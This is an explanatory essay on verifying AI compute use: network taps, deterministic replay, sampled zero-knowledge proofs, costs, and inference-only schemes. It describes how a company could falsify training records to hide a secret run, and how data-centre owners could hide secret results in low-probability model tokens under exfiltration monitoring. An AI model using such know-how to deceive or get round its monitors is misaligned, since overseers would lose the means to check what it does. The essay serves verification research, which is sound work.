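A company can publish commitments to training steps that no chip ever ran. Proofs would expose the made-up steps, but even a proof of every step wouldn't show which chips did the calculations. Suppose a company has promised to train only a small model on its main cluster, but secretly trains a large one there. It trains the small model on other chips and publishes that run's hashes as the main cluster's record. The hashes are consistent and the proofs are valid, because the calculations were done, though not on the main cluster.

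An auditor's tap on the network cables can expose this. Suppose two machines calculate gradients of 3 and 5 for the same weight and exchange them to find the average. The tap hashes both messages as they pass. If the auditor later picks this step, the trainer has to show that the recorded calculation produces messages with the same hashes. If the cluster was really training the secret model, the cables might have carried 2 and 7 instead, and the hashes would not match. This works only if an honest replay reproduces every message exactly, so the communication software has to be deterministic too.

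The tap also makes some frauds easy to detect without a proof. When a run is spread over many machines, they have to exchange results at every step, so the auditor can count these exchanges and compare the total with the number of steps in the record.

Extra data can also be easy to detect. If the trainer used twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps contain undeclared data, so a random check of one step's input misses the fraud about half the time. Seven checks all miss it with probability of about 1 in 128. If the trainer used only 10 percent more data, 49 checks give about the same confidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking whether a run stayed within a declared limit on computing would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. The trainer commits to the limit before the run, and the proof for each step adds that step's calculations to a running total. If the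 total exceeds the limit, the trainer can't produce a valid proof.

A company could therefore prove with fairly few checks that it stayed within a promised limit on computing, but proving that nobody changed a few weights or slipped in a few documents takes many more.

### Who owns the tap

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two versions of the network device. In the stronger one, the auditor owns a passive tap that copies the traffic without affecting it. In the other, the trainer's own network cards hash the traffic and sign the result, just as a GPU attests to its firmware. Many clusters could adopt such cards sooner, but the verifier would again have to trust a chip maker and its firmware. The team wants every cluster to move to auditor-owned taps eventually.

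Neither version is ready. The team wants a tap that handles at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, but NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 gigabytes per second. Commercial taps exist, but nobody has built an open design that hashes at the required speed and that both sides can inspect.

Matching the messages to the training record is another problem. NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs, arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and many messages contain partial sums rather than finished results. The team suggests a modified version of NCCL with a fixed format, a separate program that converts each message to a standard form, or an official mode from NVIDIA.

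Other researchers would put the taps at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves it. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it examined in a protected facility. In Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the trainer and the verifier each supply computers they trust. Both sets repeat the sampled work, and the two sides compare the results. The design keeps cryptographic proofs as a fallback, for use "if and when they mature".

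Taps at the edge need to cover fewer cables and can also help detect someone smuggling out a model. But they don't record the messages between machines inside the building, so they provide less direct evidence about each training step.

### What the estimates leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million, to the cost of the example run. Most of this comes from deterministic software, the only part they measured over a whole training step. When they trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, deterministic software added 1.6 percent to the time per step for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent for texts of 8,192 tokens. Their hashing program currently adds another 1.6 to 3.3 percent, which they expect to reduce to 0.5 to 1.5 percent by improving it. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps would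 take 81 terabytes and cost about $50,000 a year.

The deterministic test did not include tensor parallelism, which large runs typically use to split the arithmetic of a single layer across several GPUs. When the team tested two deterministic settings for combining these GPUs' results, the better one reduced bandwidth by 64 percent, which could make each step take 6 to 10 percent longer. The delay may be smaller if the GPUs can calculate while they exchange data. The team proposes writing a special program to avoid most of the bandwidth loss.

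The estimate also includes only a small number of proofs. For $326,000, the auditor gets 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or several layers, and proofs of 10 full steps. The single-operation checks are spread widely over the run and would catch fraud that affects many calculations. But if 1 percent of the steps are false, proofs of 10 randomly chosen steps would miss every false step 90 percent of the time. The team prices 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs at $7 million to $14 million, which would raise the total to between 9 and 24 percent of the run's price.

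Even that figure may be too low, because the price of about $14,000 for a full-step proof assumes 2,048 tokens. Meta's batches for Llama 3 eventually reached about 16 million tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many. Proving every group of 2,048 tokens would cost more than $100 million for a single step. The auditor would therefore have to sample within the batch as well, and could miss a few poisoned documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also warn that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

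They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029. This timeline depends on progress with 13 open problems, three of which they consider critical: faster deterministic attention, a fixed format for network messages, and a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Kaizen and VeriLoRA both demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation for models with more than a million weights. Taken literally, the paper's summary of open problems is therefore wrong that nobody has done this for a model with at least a million weights. The paper itself describes VeriLoRA's proofs and mentions zkDL, an earlier system for image-type networks with tens of millions of weights.

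The paper's detailed description of the problem makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. VeriLoRA proved updates to a small set of added weights and used fixed-point numbers, while Kaizen and zkDL worked on other kinds of networks. The team's target is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with at least a million weights, and its gradients must match the GPU's bit for bit.

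Earlier systems therefore show that proofs can cover backpropagation, but they don't show that this design will work. The team calls this its riskiest milestone and says a fundamental obstacle would force it to redesign the protocol. Even a successful proof for a million weights would be a small test, because the example model is 405,000 times larger.

### Traffic, models and training that the design does not cover

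The network tap records only traffic between machines. GPUs in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, a separate connection that neither version of the tap covers. The trainer still has to hash the results of each layer, but no independent device confirms that those calculations took place. GPUs with trusted hardware might hash the NVLink traffic and sign the result, but current ones lack the functions and speed to do so.

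The design also excludes sparse (mixture-of-experts) models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. For these, the trainer would have to commit to which parts of the model process each token, and the layout of the network messages would change with those choices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues started with dense models because they are simpler, but this leaves out many of the largest open models.

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning either. The team recommends starting with mathematics and programming tasks, which a fixed program can grade. The design also does not cover runs that span several data centres, partly because different organisations may control the cables between the centres.

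Silent chip errors also remain a problem, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't yet have a test that can tell these errors from deliberate changes. They cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 errors.

### Which route to build first

Researchers disagree about whether proofs deserve priority. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker, Kulp and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for now in a 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements. Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead for training at about 500,000 times and warned that the trainer would have to reveal the model's design. At that rate, proving 459 of the million steps in the $100 million run would cost about $23 billion.

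Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that this reflects how existing systems work, not a basic limit of cryptography. They describe their own overhead as about five orders of magnitude lower. The two figures are not directly comparable, because their 2 to 10 percent comes mostly from deterministic software and hashing and includes proofs of only a tiny part of the run. Proving only a sample greatly reduces the work, but it also weakens the guarantee. Baker and colleagues' judgement still describes what a trainer can use today, though the new design gives a plausible reason to expect that to change.

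Others favour special chips, with one proposal adding a chip to a GPU's memory to monitor its work and another adding verification chips to network cards. A monitor inside the machine could cover some of the activity that an outside tap misses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such chips would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. They also argue that rival countries would not want to depend on the few companies able to make them. An open design would reduce that concern but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on it.

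Their own scheme also needs new hardware, though a tap is much simpler than an AI chip, and the auditor can own it. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives another reason to prefer outside measurements, which is that signed reports from chips in a state-controlled data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own. This argument is weaker for a company that wants to reassure ordinary customers. Such a company could use existing attestation features now, at least for smaller fine-tuning jobs, and add outside evidence later.

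Some researchers would start by verifying only inference, the running of finished models. Under an agreement to pause training, monitored chips could continue to serve approved models if their owner could show that the chips did nothing else. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that a policy plan called AI 2040 recommends verifying inference first and training later. Anthropic suggests that its proofs of inference could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

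One way to check inference is to measure how well an approved model predicts a data centre's output. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, all traffic passes through a device that records commitments to that traffic, and the verifier challenges randomly chosen outputs. A token to which the approved model assigns a probability of 1 in 2 can hide at most about one bit of other information, while a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 can hide about ten. The better the approved model predicts the outputs, the less room the owner has to smuggle out the results of secret work.

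*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers further restrictions, such as wiping the machines' memory every few minutes so that new checkpoints cannot leave. It argues that any one of several such measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. It estimates that finding a way around them would take at least a year, unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

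Lui supports work on inference but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue under agreed limits. An inference-only system cannot distinguish an acceptable training run from a forbidden one, so every run has to stop or go unverified. Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between inference and training harder to police, because a company can generate training texts on chips that appear to be serving customers and then update the weights elsewhere.

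*notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes a simpler approach that avoids most of the cryptography. In its example, China and the United States want to share chips that run only an agreed model. They could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. This could work for a fixed model if both countries also guarded the building. A training run would require more cooperation, because the technicians would have to approve every restart and change of settings over several months. They might also learn the trainer's methods.

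Governments may have to start with human inspectors in any case. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would then allow data centres to reopen. Taps and replay could make this possible before full proofs are ready, provided the trainer accepts that the replay facility handles its secrets. If the trainer keeps the hashed records, it could later replace some of those replays with proofs and reveal less.
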